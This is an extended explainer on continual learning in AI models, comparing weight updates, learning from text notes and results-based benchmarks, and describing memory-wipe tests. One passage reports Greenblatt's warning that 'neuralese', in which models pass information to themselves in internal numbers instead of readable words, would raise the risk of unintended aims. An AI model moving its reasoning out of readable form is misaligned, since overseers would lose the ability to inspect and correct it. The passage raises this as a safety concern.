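The analogy is strongest for skills that people can't put into words, such as fingering a saxophone. It may be weaker for editing prose, and one of Patel's own examples suggests that saved text could help there. When he wrote an essay with a model, its first few paragraphs were bad. After he rewrote one and showed it the result, its suggestions improved, but the improvement was lost when the session ended. The improvement had come from text in the model's context, so a harness that saved the rewritten paragraphs, and not merely a summary of his taste,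 might have kept much of the benefit. It is harder to say whether this would still work after six months, when hundreds of corrections would have to fit in the context.

Not every change to the weights would satisfy Patel. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) describes a dinner at which a biologist said that her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that a model could easily be trained to do that. Patel thought this missed the point, because each laboratory prepares its slides differently and has many other small tasks of its own. People learn these from a few remarks and some experience, and building a training pipeline for each would never be worthwhile. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, sets a similar standard in Transformer's article.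 A system that learned as people do would have to gather its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it faced, and absorb the result without overwriting what it knew. By that standard, retraining a model every month on customers' chats changes the weights but doesn't provide most of what Patel wants.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Patel's first essay that the gap between how people and models learn is one of degree. People at work mostly notice that something went well or badly and adjust, and reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards for its results, could do the same. Models judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each example, but they are improving at both. Greenblatt also thought that simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably solve Patel's podcast tasks, and that nobody had yet made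 this easy to use. He agreed with much of the essay but argued that something other than a lack of learning on the job holds models back on most useful tasks. He also thought it very plausible that better continual learning would come more from building on in-context learning, so his reply does not commit him to the view that learning must change the weights.

Opinions also differ on how important continual learning is. According to Transformer, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever agreed with Patel that the problem is serious. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought that models at roughly their current level would transform the world even if they never learned continually. His view is compatible with Xu and colleagues' definition, since a frozen model can be extremely useful without learning anything on the job.

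Patel's forecasts have stayed fairly steady. In June 2025 he gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. In December 2025 he expected human-level continual learning to take another five to ten years, with partial versions arriving sooner. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), he returned to the example of the saxophone students, now in an infinite line, and concluded that at some point experience has to accumulate "into the brain". He still doesn't believe that AIs can do whole jobs as well as people if they can carry only text files between sessions.

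He also describes what would change if they could carry more. Now, a user can start a programming project with one company's assistant and finish it with another's. An assistant whose weights had absorbed months of work at a firm would be much harder to replace, and Patel compares the switch to dismissing an experienced employee and training a new one from scratch. Safety checks would also have to change, because a model that updates every day soon differs from the one inspectors examined before release. He suggests monthly or quarterly inspections instead.

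## The view that learning in text is real learning

Patel thinks an assistant limited to text files can't do a whole job as well as a person. Others think text can be enough if the assistant keeps improving what it has written. Letta set out this position at length in December 2025. It sells software for agents that learn this way, so it has a commercial interest in calling the result learning.

### An agent as weights plus context

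If a law firm and a hospital use the same model, each with its own procedures in the context, the two assistants will behave differently even though their weights are identical. Letta concludes that an agent consists of both its weights and its context, and that it can learn through changes to either one. Letta calls learning through changes to the context "learning in token space".

Letta also states this as a formal problem. An agent meets a series of T tasks, perhaps over several years and several models. At task t it has weights θₜ and a learned context cₜ, which depend on what came before, and a loss Lₜ measures how badly it does. The aim is to make the total loss as small as possible:

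L₁(θ₁, c₁) + L₂(θ₂, c₂) + … + L_T(θ_T, c_T)

Earlier research tried to reduce this total by changing θ, and Letta proposes changing c. The formula gives no reason to prefer either. But the total also falls when a company releases a better model or an engineer rewrites the instructions, so a lower total doesn't show that the agent learned from its own work.

Letta wants agents to refine and condense their notes between sessions, as people do with their memories. The payroll assistant, for example, could merge its notes on separate failures into one piece of general advice. Letta doesn't claim that keeping a log is enough, since the model would have to reread more raw records on every run as the log grew.

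Text has practical advantages too. A manager can read the merged note, see that it is wrong, and restore yesterday's version. The firm can give the same note to its next model, but would lose whatever it had trained into the old one. Text can also keep more detail from feedback. Reinforcement learning often reduces an attempt to a single score, but a note can record that the client disliked the second paragraph and why.

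Learning in weights also raises the problem of whose experience to train on. A company with millions of users must either keep separate weights for each user or train shared weights on everyone's private experience and risk leaking it. Letta mentions Cursor's code-completion model as an exception to the rule that deployed models don't keep training, but that training improves one model that all users share.

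Letta expects agents to eventually learn partly through weight updates, because long contexts take a lot of compute to process. An agent could use its notes to generate training examples, train the current model on those examples, and keep the notes for the next model.

By June 2026, Letta was more critical of what agents could do, writing that models "do not reliably create durable context for future tasks". Some notes become vague after repeated rewriting, while others stay too specific to help with new tasks. Notes also don't consistently change behaviour in later sessions, or when a different model reads them. This weakens the argument from portability, since a firm can always copy a file to a new model but can't be sure the model will work better with it.

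Letta blames the way developers train models. A programming agent earns a reward for fixing a bug, but not for noticing which parts of the codebase keep breaking. Letta proposes memory models that would train on series of tasks and earn rewards when their notes helped with later tasks. Agents could therefore learn well in text only after training had changed a model's weights.

*Memento* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence that the general approach can work. The system left its language models unchanged and stored each task's situation, plan and result as a case. For a new task, it retrieved similar cases, including failures, and gave them to the planning model. This memory raised scores by 4.7 to 9.6 percentage points on tasks outside the original set. The design also allows a small neural network to learn which cases are worth retrieving. That network's weights do change,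 so Xu, Dai and Zhang could accept this part as learning under their definition.

### Notes now, a better model later

Some people expect ordinary engineering to supply most of what an assistant needs, an approach called prosaic continual learning. When the assistant finishes a task, it writes short notes, such as "this company wants replies in German", and longer documentation. The notes go into every later context, and the documentation stays on disk for the assistant to open when needed.

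Deciding what to write is the difficult part, because the model has to identify what it learned only in this session and predict how the next reader will interpret a short note. Supporters of the approach suspect that this difficulty made early memory features poor, and they think developers can train models to do better. A developer could have a model write notes after a task, give them to a new session, and score that session on a mix of similar and unrelated tasks. The unrelated tasks would train the model to ignore notes that don't apply, and a length penalty would keep the notes short. This method has not yet been tested.

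As a rough calculation, suppose a context holds a million tokens and a task needs half of them, which leaves 500,000 for notes. An assistant that does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens about each would fill that space in 50 days, or in 500 days if it wrote a tenth as much. Before then the developer would probably release a new model, which could shorten the old notes and might also have a larger context.

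The argument separates having the right information from being more capable in general. Notes supply the information, but general capability improves only when the developer trains the next model. Replacing the model often causes problems for anything an assistant has stored in its weights, while notes survive the change. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, Zvi Mowshowitz asks what would happen to learning on the fly if the model reset every two months.

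Supporters add that the difference from continual training shrinks as new models arrive more often. If a developer trained each hour's lessons into a copy of the model and then switched to the copy, the model would appear to users to learn continuously. But this works only if the lessons come from the assistant's own work. A new general model may be better at everything and still contain nothing from one firm's six months of customer calls, in which case what the assistant learned at the firm is only in its notes.

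### How much experience fits in a context

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also says that models learn from their context. In February 2026 he told Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that in-context learning is like human learning on the job, "but a little weaker and a little short term". He said a million tokens can amount to days of human learning. A new programmer might need six months to understand a codebase that a model can read into its context before starting work.

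Patel replied that programming may be a special case, because the codebase already records much of what a newcomer has to learn. He asked when a model would match a video editor who had spent six months learning his tastes. Amodei expected a future model to study the old interviews, the history of edits and the audience's reactions, and to ask the staff questions. The model would then learn whatever people had recorded or could explain, but it might not learn a preference that neither Patel nor his editor had ever put into words.

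Amodei regards longer contexts as an engineering problem. In an earlier interview, transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), he said there was no reason a context couldn't hold 100 million words, roughly what a person hears in a lifetime. He thought this would fill many, but not all, of the gaps left by the lack of continual learning. When Patel objected that models get worse as contexts grow, Amodei suggested that developers may have trained the models on shorter contexts than those used later.

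How much experience a context can hold depends heavily on how a system records it. According to Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference*, a million tokens of screenshots cover at most half an hour of computer work, and eight months would take 10 billion tokens. If text and audio were enough, about 40 million tokens might hold several months. Amodei's estimate of days is therefore reasonable for an assistant that reads documents, but much too high for one that learns by watching a screen. A context also differs from human memory in what it keeps. Someone who read a book on negotiation a year ago may have forgotten every sentence and still negotiate better. A context keeps the sentences, but the model has to turn them into skill again on each run.

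Amodei told Patel that, besides relying on context, Anthropic was working on a single model that learns on the job. He gave this a good chance of success within a year or two, but thought existing methods might be enough for most of AI's economic effects without it.

Greenblatt thought that better continual learning might well come from building on in-context learning, and mentioned "neuralese" as one possible route, in which a model passes information to itself in internal numbers instead of words. Greenblatt warned that this would greatly increase the risk of models pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. It would also remove one of the main attractions of learning in text, which is that a manager can read the notes. Letta expects future agents to use compressed memories that people can't understand, which is hard to reconcile with its case for text that anyone can inspect.

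### What a model can work out from examples

Models can do more than repeat what their notes say, which makes it easier to call the result learning. *MatheMagic* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) tested models on arithmetic with altered rules. Under one rule, every result is 5 too high, so 123 + 10 makes 138. Other rules swap digits or change the meaning of the plus sign. The model sees worked examples and has to infer the rule and apply it to a new sum.

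With no examples, GPT-5 scored 19.8%, about what it would get by using ordinary arithmetic. Eight examples raised its score to 73.3%, and 512 raised it to 87.2%. Its training was mostly a hindrance on this task, so the improvement had to come from the context. But the ability varied greatly between models. A small model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 17.4% without examples and 16.9% with 512.

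Stating the rule helped even more. GPT-5 scored 83.7% with a description of the rule and no examples, about as well as it did with 64 examples and no description. This supports Letta's preference for edited notes over raw logs, because one correct sentence can replace dozens of records. Changing the weights was less effective. When O'Brien and colleagues trained models on some of the altered rules, the models improved modestly on those rules and hardly at all on most others.

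Picking up a rule from examples in a prompt can count as learning even if, as a sceptic could say, the examples only switch on an ability the model already had. People also use abilities they already have when they learn a new card game. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, found good evidence that the ability is there first. She traced the parts of several models that handle abstract rules and found them at work before the models had seen enough examples to answer well. She then copied internal activity from runs with more examples into runs with none, which raised accuracy from 1% to 56%. The examples gave the rule-following machinery already in the weights something to work on.

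The finding is compatible with Byrnes's worry that some subjects need machinery the model lacks. But Letta reports that models trained only on text from before 1930 can learn from their context to program in Python, a language created in 1991. Byrnes proposed a similar experiment with linear algebra, and predicted that the model would fail on hard questions that the textbook doesn't answer. Letta doesn't say how hard the programs were, and a short program may need little more than a good example to imitate.

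Text in the context may even allow some uses of experience that training does not. In experiments from the 1920s, rats that explored a maze seemed to learn things they had no use for at the time but could use later. *Latent learning* (2025) suggests that memory of particular episodes helps with this kind of reuse, while learning in weights may stay closer to the task or format of the original experience. For example, a support assistant trained on records to answer questions about refunds might not notice that the same records reveal a faulty product, but it could reexamine them if they were in its context.

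### The resemblance to gradient descent

Letta also appeals to research that compares in-context learning with gradient descent, the procedure developers use to train weights. A small example shows the connection. Suppose the context says that 1 goes with 2 and that 2 goes with 4, and asks what goes with 3. A training program could look for a number w that turns each input into its output by multiplication. If it starts from w = 0 and takes one step of size η, it gets

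w = (η / 2) × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 5η

With η = 0.4, w is 2 and the prediction for 3 is 6.

An attention layer, the part of a language model that draws information from earlier text, can reach the same answer without storing any w. It compares the new input with each old one, here by multiplying them, and uses the results to weight the old outputs:

0.2 × [2 × (1 × 3) + 4 × (2 × 3)] = 6

The factor 0.2 is η / 2, which is part of the layer's fixed weights. Both calculations add up the same products in a different order.

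von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proved that this works in general for one simplified attention layer and one training step on problems of this type. The simplification removes softmax, an operation that turns the comparisons into shares adding up to one. They also trained small models on such problems, and the models either arrived at the predicted weights or behaved much like gradient descent. Even so, they expected their result to explain only "a limited part of a complex process".

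Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, did without the simplification. Let a be what the attention layer passes on when the model sees only the question, and a′ what it passes on when the context is there too. The next layer multiplies its input by weights W. Now add to W the matrix

ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Applying the changed weights to a gives exactly Wa′. The model therefore produces the same output with the context as it would without it if its weights were changed by ΔW.

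This equation doesn't prove that reading is a form of training. The computer never calculates ΔW, and each question needs a different one, so in general no single change to the weights can replace the context exactly. Dherin and colleagues also point out that the equation holds for a network with random weights. Such a network can't make sensible use of its examples, so the equation alone can't show that a model has learned from them. Their experiments provide more evidence of learning. In a small model, the implied changes reduced errors in much the same way as real training did. They also found one fixed change that roughly reproduced the effect of a context on new questions, though only in a single-layer model that solved simple numerical problems.

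The resemblance is less convincing in an ordinary language model. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, compared in-context learning with gradient descent in LLaMa-7B. Plain gradient descent ignores the order of examples within a batch because it averages over them, but the model's answers changed when the same examples were reordered in the prompt. The two processes also affected the model's predictions differently. The paper concluded that the equivalence between them "remains an open hypothesis".

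Letta's view doesn't depend on how this dispute is resolved. If a model infers a rule from examples and applies it correctly, it has done something worth calling learning, whether or not the mechanism resembles training. Even a perfect match with gradient descent wouldn't persuade Xu, Dai and Zhang, who object that the effect disappears when the examples are removed.

### When the text is gone

Transformer illustrates that objection with Leonard, the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories, so he tattoos clues on his body. Without the clues, he would be the same as before.

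Supporters of this view reply that people and organizations also keep some of their ability in writing. An accountant may handle a rare tax case well because she wrote down how she did it four years ago. An airline that rewrites its maintenance manual after an accident has learned from the accident, and the lesson can outlast every mechanic who was there. Losing the manual would make the airline worse at its job, but it wouldn't show that the airline had never learned. Learning stored in weights can also be removed, since a developer who removes an adapter removes whatever it added.

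This reply works for the accountant with her notebook, or the agent with its memory store. It doesn't show that the accountant or the model alone has improved. Letta and its critics can therefore agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether "it" has learned, because Letta means the whole system and its critics mean the model alone. Letta's meaning is usually more useful to a firm that buys the whole system. The narrower meaning matters when the firm wants to know what it would still have if it lost the notes.

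An airline's manual adds nothing to what the airline can do if nobody follows it. Similarly, a saved lesson counts as learning only if the agent finds it at the right moment and acts differently because of it. Letta says current models often fail to do this. Some skills may also never be fully captured in writing. Patel's saxophone student would still have to practise even if she kept her notebook for life.

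People seem to have a quick way of learning that resembles a model's use of its context. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* (2024) contrasts it with slow improvement through trial and error. People can pick up a simple rule quickly, but learn more gradually when no simple rule governs the task. In neural networks, in-context learning works better when related examples are grouped together, whereas training the weights works better when they are shuffled. Psychologists call both the quick and the slow kind learning in people, which is a fair reason to use the word for both in machines. The parallel is incomplete, because a person who has worked out a rule can often remember it the next day without writing it down.

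## The view that only measured improvement matters, and where the three views part

A third group of researchers says a system learns if its experience makes it better at later work, whether that experience is stored in its weights, its notes or both. Similarly, a firm that wants its invoices done properly may not care what psychologists would call learning.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) accepts any combination of a model and a way of learning. In one of its tasks, a system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The column names are obscure, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for some other goods. The system can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and the fewer it uses, the higher it scores. If it works out the conventions early, it can answer later questions with fewer queries. The score depends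 only on the queries, so the system could write the conventions in a notepad, keep the whole history in its context or train an adapter on the conventions.

A strong model might need few queries from the start, so Asawa and colleagues also measure gain, which is the system's score minus its score in a stateless run. Suppose a strong assistant scores 80 with its experience and 78 without it, while a weaker one scores 50 and 30. The weaker assistant has learned much more, since its gain is 20 and the strong one's is 2, but most buyers would still want the strong one.

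*Continual Learning Exam* also ranks learners without regard to storage. Its five tiers are based mainly on how much an agent decides for itself. In the lowest tier, fixed rules determine what an agent learns from and when. Agents in higher tiers make those decisions themselves, adapt to unfamiliar fields and plan research. Those in the top tier also choose their own research problems.

People who hold one of the other views can accept much of this. Letta calls continual learning "orthogonal to the mechanism for learning itself", and its FrontierMemory benchmark measures improvement. Xu, Dai and Zhang agree that notes can improve an agent's performance, but they don't think that settles whether the model has learned.

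### Different changes need different abilities

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) also allows any kind of update, including none, and argues that "continual learning" covers several abilities. It tests four kinds of change:

- The model moves between unrelated subjects, such as finance and biology.
- Some facts change while others stay the same, as between monthly copies of Wikipedia.
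- The task stays the same but the data drifts, as when a model predicts share prices from company reports year after year.
- The agent's own actions change its surroundings. It might rename an email label, for instance, and then have to use the new name.

These changes can require opposite responses. When a fact changes, the model should replace one belief and leave the rest alone. When financial data drifts, it should keep the patterns that last and ignore those peculiar to one year. A method that quickly adopts whatever it saw last may therefore do well on changed facts and badly on financial data. On this argument, the kind of change determines whether a better prompt is enough or the weights have to change.

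In these experiments, no method handled every kind of change well, and prompts alone fell short in most settings. Most of the evidence comes from one model with 8 billion parameters, running without its reasoning mode, and a larger model might need new weights less often. But similar evidence comes from robotics. *Physical AI* (2026) reports that on LIBERO, a benchmark of robot tasks, plain training on one task after another could help more with new tasks than specialized methods did. Plain training retained old tasks less well, though, and a single score for "learning" would hide that difference.

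*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* treats prompts and weights alike in its protocol, but it concludes that the weakness of prompts calls for "actual learning". In that conclusion, it uses "learning" in the same sense as Xu and colleagues.

### What equal scores can hide

The best argument for judging by results is that users want results. If two assistants handle next month's invoices equally well at the same price, a firm has little reason to prefer the one whose weights have changed. Judging by results also lets researchers compare methods without first agreeing on what learning is, and it discourages companies from advertising a mechanism that doesn't help.

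But two systems with equal scores today may differ in ways that matter later. One may be unable to do the task without its notes, while the other keeps its skill. They may also differ in cost. In Asawa and colleagues' tests, two memory methods running on GPT-5.4 each achieved about 8% of the improvement available to them, but one cost $14 per run and the other $63.

Cost also depends on how often a system uses what it has learned. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) gives the average cost over N uses as

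(cost of preparing the memory + cost of maintaining it) / N + cost of each use

Suppose training an adapter costs $200 more than writing notes, but saves 5 cents per task because the model no longer has to read them. If upkeep costs nothing, the adapter pays for itself after 4,000 tasks (200 / 0.05). A firm that changes its procedures after 1,000 tasks would spend less with notes, even if both systems scored the same on every task.

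It is harder to tell from a score whether a system can keep improving. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* tested a system using Mem0 on the same 50 questions as it took in more practice conversations. After 64 conversations, the system scored about 3 percentage points higher than it did without accumulated memory, but after 256 it scored almost 12 points lower. Someone who tested it only after 64 conversations would have called it a learner and expected further improvement.

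Weights also have limited capacity. The same work cites an estimate that a model can store about two bits of knowledge per weight, which would give an adapter with 10 million weights room for about 2.5 megabytes. It proposes that once this space is nearly full, new training starts to overwrite what the adapter already stores. A memory store can keep growing, but useful notes become harder to find among the others.

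Supporters of the results view can answer that all of these things are measurable. Asawa and colleagues already publish costs, and a tester can run a system for longer or remove its notes. This is a good answer, but the view still depends on storage more than it first appears to, because measuring gain requires a stateless run, and the tester has to know where the experience is stored to set one up. Emptying the memory store is enough for an agent that only keeps notes. If the agent has also trained an adapter, the tester must remove that too or restore an earlier version, or the "stateless" run will still benefit from experience.

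### Where the views disagree

**Must the ability survive losing the store?** All three sides expect an agent with fixed weights to lose any ability that came from its notes when someone empties the store. They differ only over whether to call that ability learned. People who judge by results mainly want to know whether the store is likely to disappear. No experiment could settle the wording, because even if notes did as well as training in some field, Xu and colleagues would still say that the two systems had changed in different places.

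**Can notes carry skill as well as facts?** This is mostly a question of fact. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tested an agent with fixed weights on 97 tasks. The agent, running on Mistral Large, succeeded in 6% of attempts without memory, 10% with stored experience and 17% with written rules. Of the 84 tasks it never solved without memory, it solved 22 with the rules and 5 with stored experience.

So notes can store more than facts about a customer. But the system saved a rule when the agent first failed a task and retrieved it for later attempts at the same task, so the result doesn't show that the agent had acquired a broader skill. The agent was also less consistent with rules, retaining 65% of the solutions it had found, compared with 88% when it used stored experience.

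Part of the dispute is over the word "skill." If it means something no one can put into words, as in Patel's saxophone example, written notes can't contain it by definition. If it means doing a job better, a procedure or saved code may be enough.

**Do notes generalize to new tasks?** This is a question of fact, and probably the most important one for choosing how to build a system. Letta and its critics disagree about how often agents will find good general rules and apply them well enough to make training unnecessary.

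The evidence that Xu and colleagues cite is mixed. Mosbach and colleagues (2023) found that a model trained on a few examples generalized to other kinds of data about as well as the same model given the same examples in its context. Yao and colleagues (2026) found that agents did better when they stored their reflections in weights instead of outside the model, and that the advantage was larger on types of question they hadn't seen. Neither result settles what a leading model could do with a year of well-kept notes.

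Xu and colleagues propose a benchmark that would compare four versions of the same model: one that retrieves past cases, one that retrieves written rules, one that consolidates experience into its weights, and one that combines these methods. Each version would get the same examples and computing power, and researchers would test each with and without what it had saved. This would be fair to all three views because it would measure performance and dependence on notes separately.

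**Can weight updates avoid damage?** This is also a question of fact, and it is disputed. *Prosaic Continual Learning* says that updating a model while it is in use generally either causes catastrophic forgetting or allows only very small changes. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. He has a stake in being right, because he co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously.

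There is evidence for both positions. Hou and colleagues describe experiments in which further training damaged models' reasoning, reading comprehension and knowledge of particular fields. The damage grew with model size, at least between 1 and 7 billion parameters. But some apparent forgetting was recoverable. In other experiments, models with up to 10 billion parameters absorbed large new collections of text with almost no loss, because the developers mixed in a little of the old data and adjusted the pace of training.

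Combining notes with training may also help. *Learning, Fast and Slow* describes a method that puts task-specific lessons in the context while training the weights more gradually. The trained models stayed closer to the original model than those trained by reinforcement learning alone, and forgot less. Developers can therefore limit forgetting in controlled training, but it is less clear whether an agent could do so month after month, using only the experience it gathers at work.

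Letta objects that modern models are too large to save a full copy after every update, so bad training is harder to undo than a bad note. Adapters weaken this objection because they are much smaller. An agent can also forget its notes, in a sense, when old entries fall so far down the search results that it never reads them.

### What each view predicts

In this table, each view makes predictions about the kind of system it favours. The weights view favours a system that consolidates experience into its weights, the text view favours one that keeps refining its notes, and the results view favours any system that improves with experience. "Yes" means that repeated failures by well-built systems would count against the view itself.

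| Test | Learning must change the model | Learning in text is real learning | Only measured improvement matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the improvement survive wiping the memory store? | It survives. **Yes**: otherwise training has not internalized the experience. | Most of it disappears. **No**: the learning was in the notes. | No prediction. **No**, though a buyer may care. |
| Do scores rise over repeated tasks because of experience? | They rise. **Yes**, against the claim that training is useful, but not against the definition. | They rise. **Yes**: notes that never help are only records. | They rise if the system learns. **No**: a system that fails has not learned. |
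| Does experience help on related, unseen tasks? | It helps more than notes do when the model can't work out the rule from its context. **Yes**: this is the main claim about performance. | It helps if the notes contain general lessons. **Yes**: otherwise the agent has only saved answers. | It depends on the system and the kind of change. **No**. |
| Do old skills survive? | They survive if training is careful. **Yes**, against the practicality of training, but not against the definition. | They survive because the weights stay fixed and users can restore old notes. **Yes**, against the claim that forgetting is easy to prevent. | A good learner keeps useful skills. **No**: the failure counts against the system. |
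| Do the weights change during deployment? | They change, or some other trained part does. **No**: a system without such a change has not learned, by definition. | They needn't change. **No**. | They needn't change. **No**. |

The results view has no "yes" in its column because it is a standard for judging systems, not a theory of how they improve. When a system fails a test, supporters of this view conclude that it hasn't learned, but they have no reason to change the standard.

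Their strongest claim, that a buyer can ignore the mechanism, could be wrong. Suppose two assistants had equal scores and costs after a year, but the one with trained weights usually kept improving while the one with notes levelled off. A buyer who knew where each assistant kept its experience would choose better than one who looked only at past results. Asawa and colleagues didn't test any systems that update their weights, so their results can't show whether this happens.

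## Does the improvement survive when the memory store is wiped?

A buyer can test whether an assistant's improvement depends on its memory store by wiping the store and testing the assistant again. If six months of improvement disappear, the improvement depended on the store. If most of it remains, that part is stored elsewhere, and the weights are the obvious candidate, though not the only one.

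### Running the test

The tester scores the assistant three times: before it has any experience, after it has worked for a while and can use its store, and again with the store empty. Say the test consists of 100 support tickets that the assistant never sees in its ordinary work. It solves 40 at the start, 70 with its notes and 43 without them. The share of the gain that persists is

(score after the wipe − score before use) / (score with the store − score before use) = (43 − 40) / (70 − 40) = 0.1

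A tenth of the gain seems to have survived. But 3 tickets in 100 is well within sampling noise. If the first and last runs used separate samples of 100 tickets, the standard error of the difference between them would be

√(0.40 × 0.60 / 100 + 0.43 × 0.57 / 100) ≈ 0.07

or 7 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about twice that far in each direction, from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 17. The assistant may have kept nothing, or it may have kept more than half of what it gained. The fall from 70 to 43, on the other hand, is too large to put down to chance.

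Using the same tickets in every run reduces the noise that comes from some tickets being harder than others. If the wiped assistant solved 11 tickets that it had failed at the start and failed 8 that it had solved, the standard error would be a little over 4 points, still too large for a 3-point difference to mean much. With separate samples, each run would need about 2,100 tickets before the interval around a 3-point difference excluded zero.

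The assistant must also save nothing during the test runs. Otherwise it will refill its store after the wipe, and what it saves from earlier tickets will help it with later ones.

A fourth run checks whether the store is enough by itself to produce the gain. The tester gives the store to a fresh copy of the original model, in the same harness, and runs the tickets again. If the copy scores about 70 instead of 40, the store is enough, and the gain didn't require any other change in the old assistant. The wipe and this transplant have four possible combined results.

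| After the wipe, the old assistant | Given the store, a fresh copy | Where the improvement probably is |
|---|---|---|
| Loses the gain | Gains as much | In the store |
| Keeps the gain | Gains nothing | In the weights, or somewhere the tester forgot to clear |
| Loses the gain | Gains nothing | In both, with each useless alone, as when an adapter has learned to read notes that the original model can't use |
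| Keeps the gain | Gains as much | In both, with either one sufficient |

The fresh copy should be the same model, because notes may work less well for a different one. In *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026), programming agents improved when they used another model's notes, but improved more with their own.

Moving a memory store between different models can still show whether a gain comes from the stored text. In *Learning on the Job*, Mistral Large's success rate on banking tasks rose from 6.4% to 28.9% when it read a store that Claude Sonnet 5 had built, and Sonnet's rose from 24.8% to 31.4% with Mistral's store. The two models share no weights, so these gains can only have come from the text. Mistral gained more mainly because Sonnet had solved many more of the tasks that Mistral failed, so Sonnet's store contained more that Mistral could use. The company that ran the experiment sells the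 memory system, and it tested the models on the same tasks the notes came from. The result shows that one model's notes can help another, but it is little evidence that they would help on other tasks.

### When the result is known in advance

If an assistant's weights are frozen, wiping its memory store returns it to the state it was in when the firm installed it. Any difference between its results before use and after the wipe is therefore due to chance. We can predict without an experiment that the gain will disappear, and people who count notes as learning never supposed that the assistant kept the notes' contents anywhere but the store.

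If an assistant with supposedly frozen weights keeps much of its gain after the wipe, the tester has probably missed something, or the weights aren't frozen. For a frozen system, then, the wipe mostly checks the tester's own work. *Learning on the Job* has a related comparison, made when the stores were new. In the first round of 97 tasks, Mistral solved 5 and 9 in the two versions with memory and 6 in the version without it. Memory tools made no detectable difference until there was something in the store.

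Removing part of the store can reveal effects that nobody could predict from the design. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) let 13 agents explore a simulated island for 30 hours each. All ran on Claude Opus 4.7 with fixed weights and kept notes in text files. The researchers then gave them goals and compared them with agents whose memory files were blank. When the goal was to move objects to the top of a high point called the Spire, the experienced agents averaged 10.3 objects and the blank ones averaged 3.5.

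The researchers next erased single ideas. One agent had noted that throwing a rock hard enough produced extra building blocks. Without that note, it built an average of two towers instead of six, while its scores on the other goals did not change. Another agent had written, wrongly, that it couldn't stack blocks reliably by placing them, and it built taller towers after the researchers deleted the note. So a store can contain both helpful and harmful entries, and a full wipe measures only their combined effect. For example, the support assistant's helpful notes might add 35 points while a few wrong ones subtract 5, and a full wipe would show only the net gain of 30.

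When test tasks are long, a good score after the wipe may reflect quick relearning rather than retained learning. On the island, experienced and blank agents did about equally well at building the tallest tower they could. Cloos and colleagues suggest that an agent may learn the necessary skill during the hour-long test. Short tasks reduce this problem, as does looking at how the agent performs in its first few minutes.

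Outsiders often can't see what the company behind a commercial assistant does with a user's experience, so wiping the memory store may be informative. The assistant's score from before the user started is a poor baseline if it is six months old, because the company may have upgraded the model since. A new account opened on the day of the wipe is a better baseline, as it presumably runs on the current model without the user's history. But if the company has trained the model on everyone's conversations, the new account will benefit as much as the old one, and comparing the two won't reveal the effect of that training.

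### A robot arm with both kinds of memory

A wipe is also informative when a system has both a store and new weights. *Externalise the Memory* (Tu, 2026) describes such a test in a simulation where a model had to move a robot arm to within 5 centimetres of a cube. One version kept lessons from its past attempts, each with a picture of how the attempt had started. Tu trained four adapters on that version's behaviour to see whether its experience would pass into the weights. The adapters differed in whether their training text included the model's reasoning, the gist of the lessons, both or neither. With each adapter, the model then made 100 attempts without the store and 100 with it.

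| Weights | Successes without the store | Successes with the store |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no adapter | 22 | 48 |
| Adapter trained on actions only | 25 | 53 |
| Adapter trained on actions and reasoning | 15 | 49 |
| Adapter trained on actions and lessons | 19 | 55 |
| Adapter trained on all three | 26 | 53 |

The original model's score of 22 comes from a separate run with different starting positions, so it is only a rough guide, but the pattern is clear. Every adapter lost at least 27 successes when the store was removed, and with the store, the original model scored about the same as any of the trained versions. This matches the first row of the earlier table, where the gain disappears when the store is removed and transfers to another model given the store.

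A hundred attempts are too few to rule out a smaller contribution from the adapters. When Tu compared the original model with the adapter that scored 49, the interval included a gain of up to 14.6 successes from the adapter. Tu had also planned to look for a 10-point benefit from including the lessons and the reasoning in the training, and found 1 point. A later calculation showed that the experiment had about a one-in-four chance of detecting a 10-point benefit. Tu therefore withdrew the claim that the memory had entered the weights, without declaring it false. More published wipe tests would benefit from that calculation, preferably done before the experiment.

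The arm's movements showed that training had changed something. On average, all four adapters aimed their first move about as the version with memory did. But they made much the same correction on every attempt, while the version with memory varied its correction with the situation. Tu offers this explanation as exploratory. If it is right, the weights did change in a real way, but the success rate didn't reflect it because training had transferred the average correction and not the adjustment to each situation, which was what helped.

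A result on one reaching task is weak evidence that experience should be kept in a memory store. Tu used small adapters and a single round of training, and on a harder task the store's advantage was only 6 points, which could be due to chance.

### What else the tester has to clear

Emptying the official memory store may leave plenty behind. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* warns that a system with accumulated experience may combine external memory with conversation history and the state of its tools, so a drop in its score needn't identify which of them mattered. A tester should look in at least these places:

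- **Chat history.** Claude can search old conversations as well as its saved topics. Deleting only the topics would leave the conversations they came from.
- **Files in the workspace.** The island agents could write programs as well as notes, including routines for arranging blocks. Someone who blanked the notes and forgot the programs would have left some of the skill in place.
- **Prompts.** A lesson may have found its way into the assistant's standing instructions or the team's documentation.
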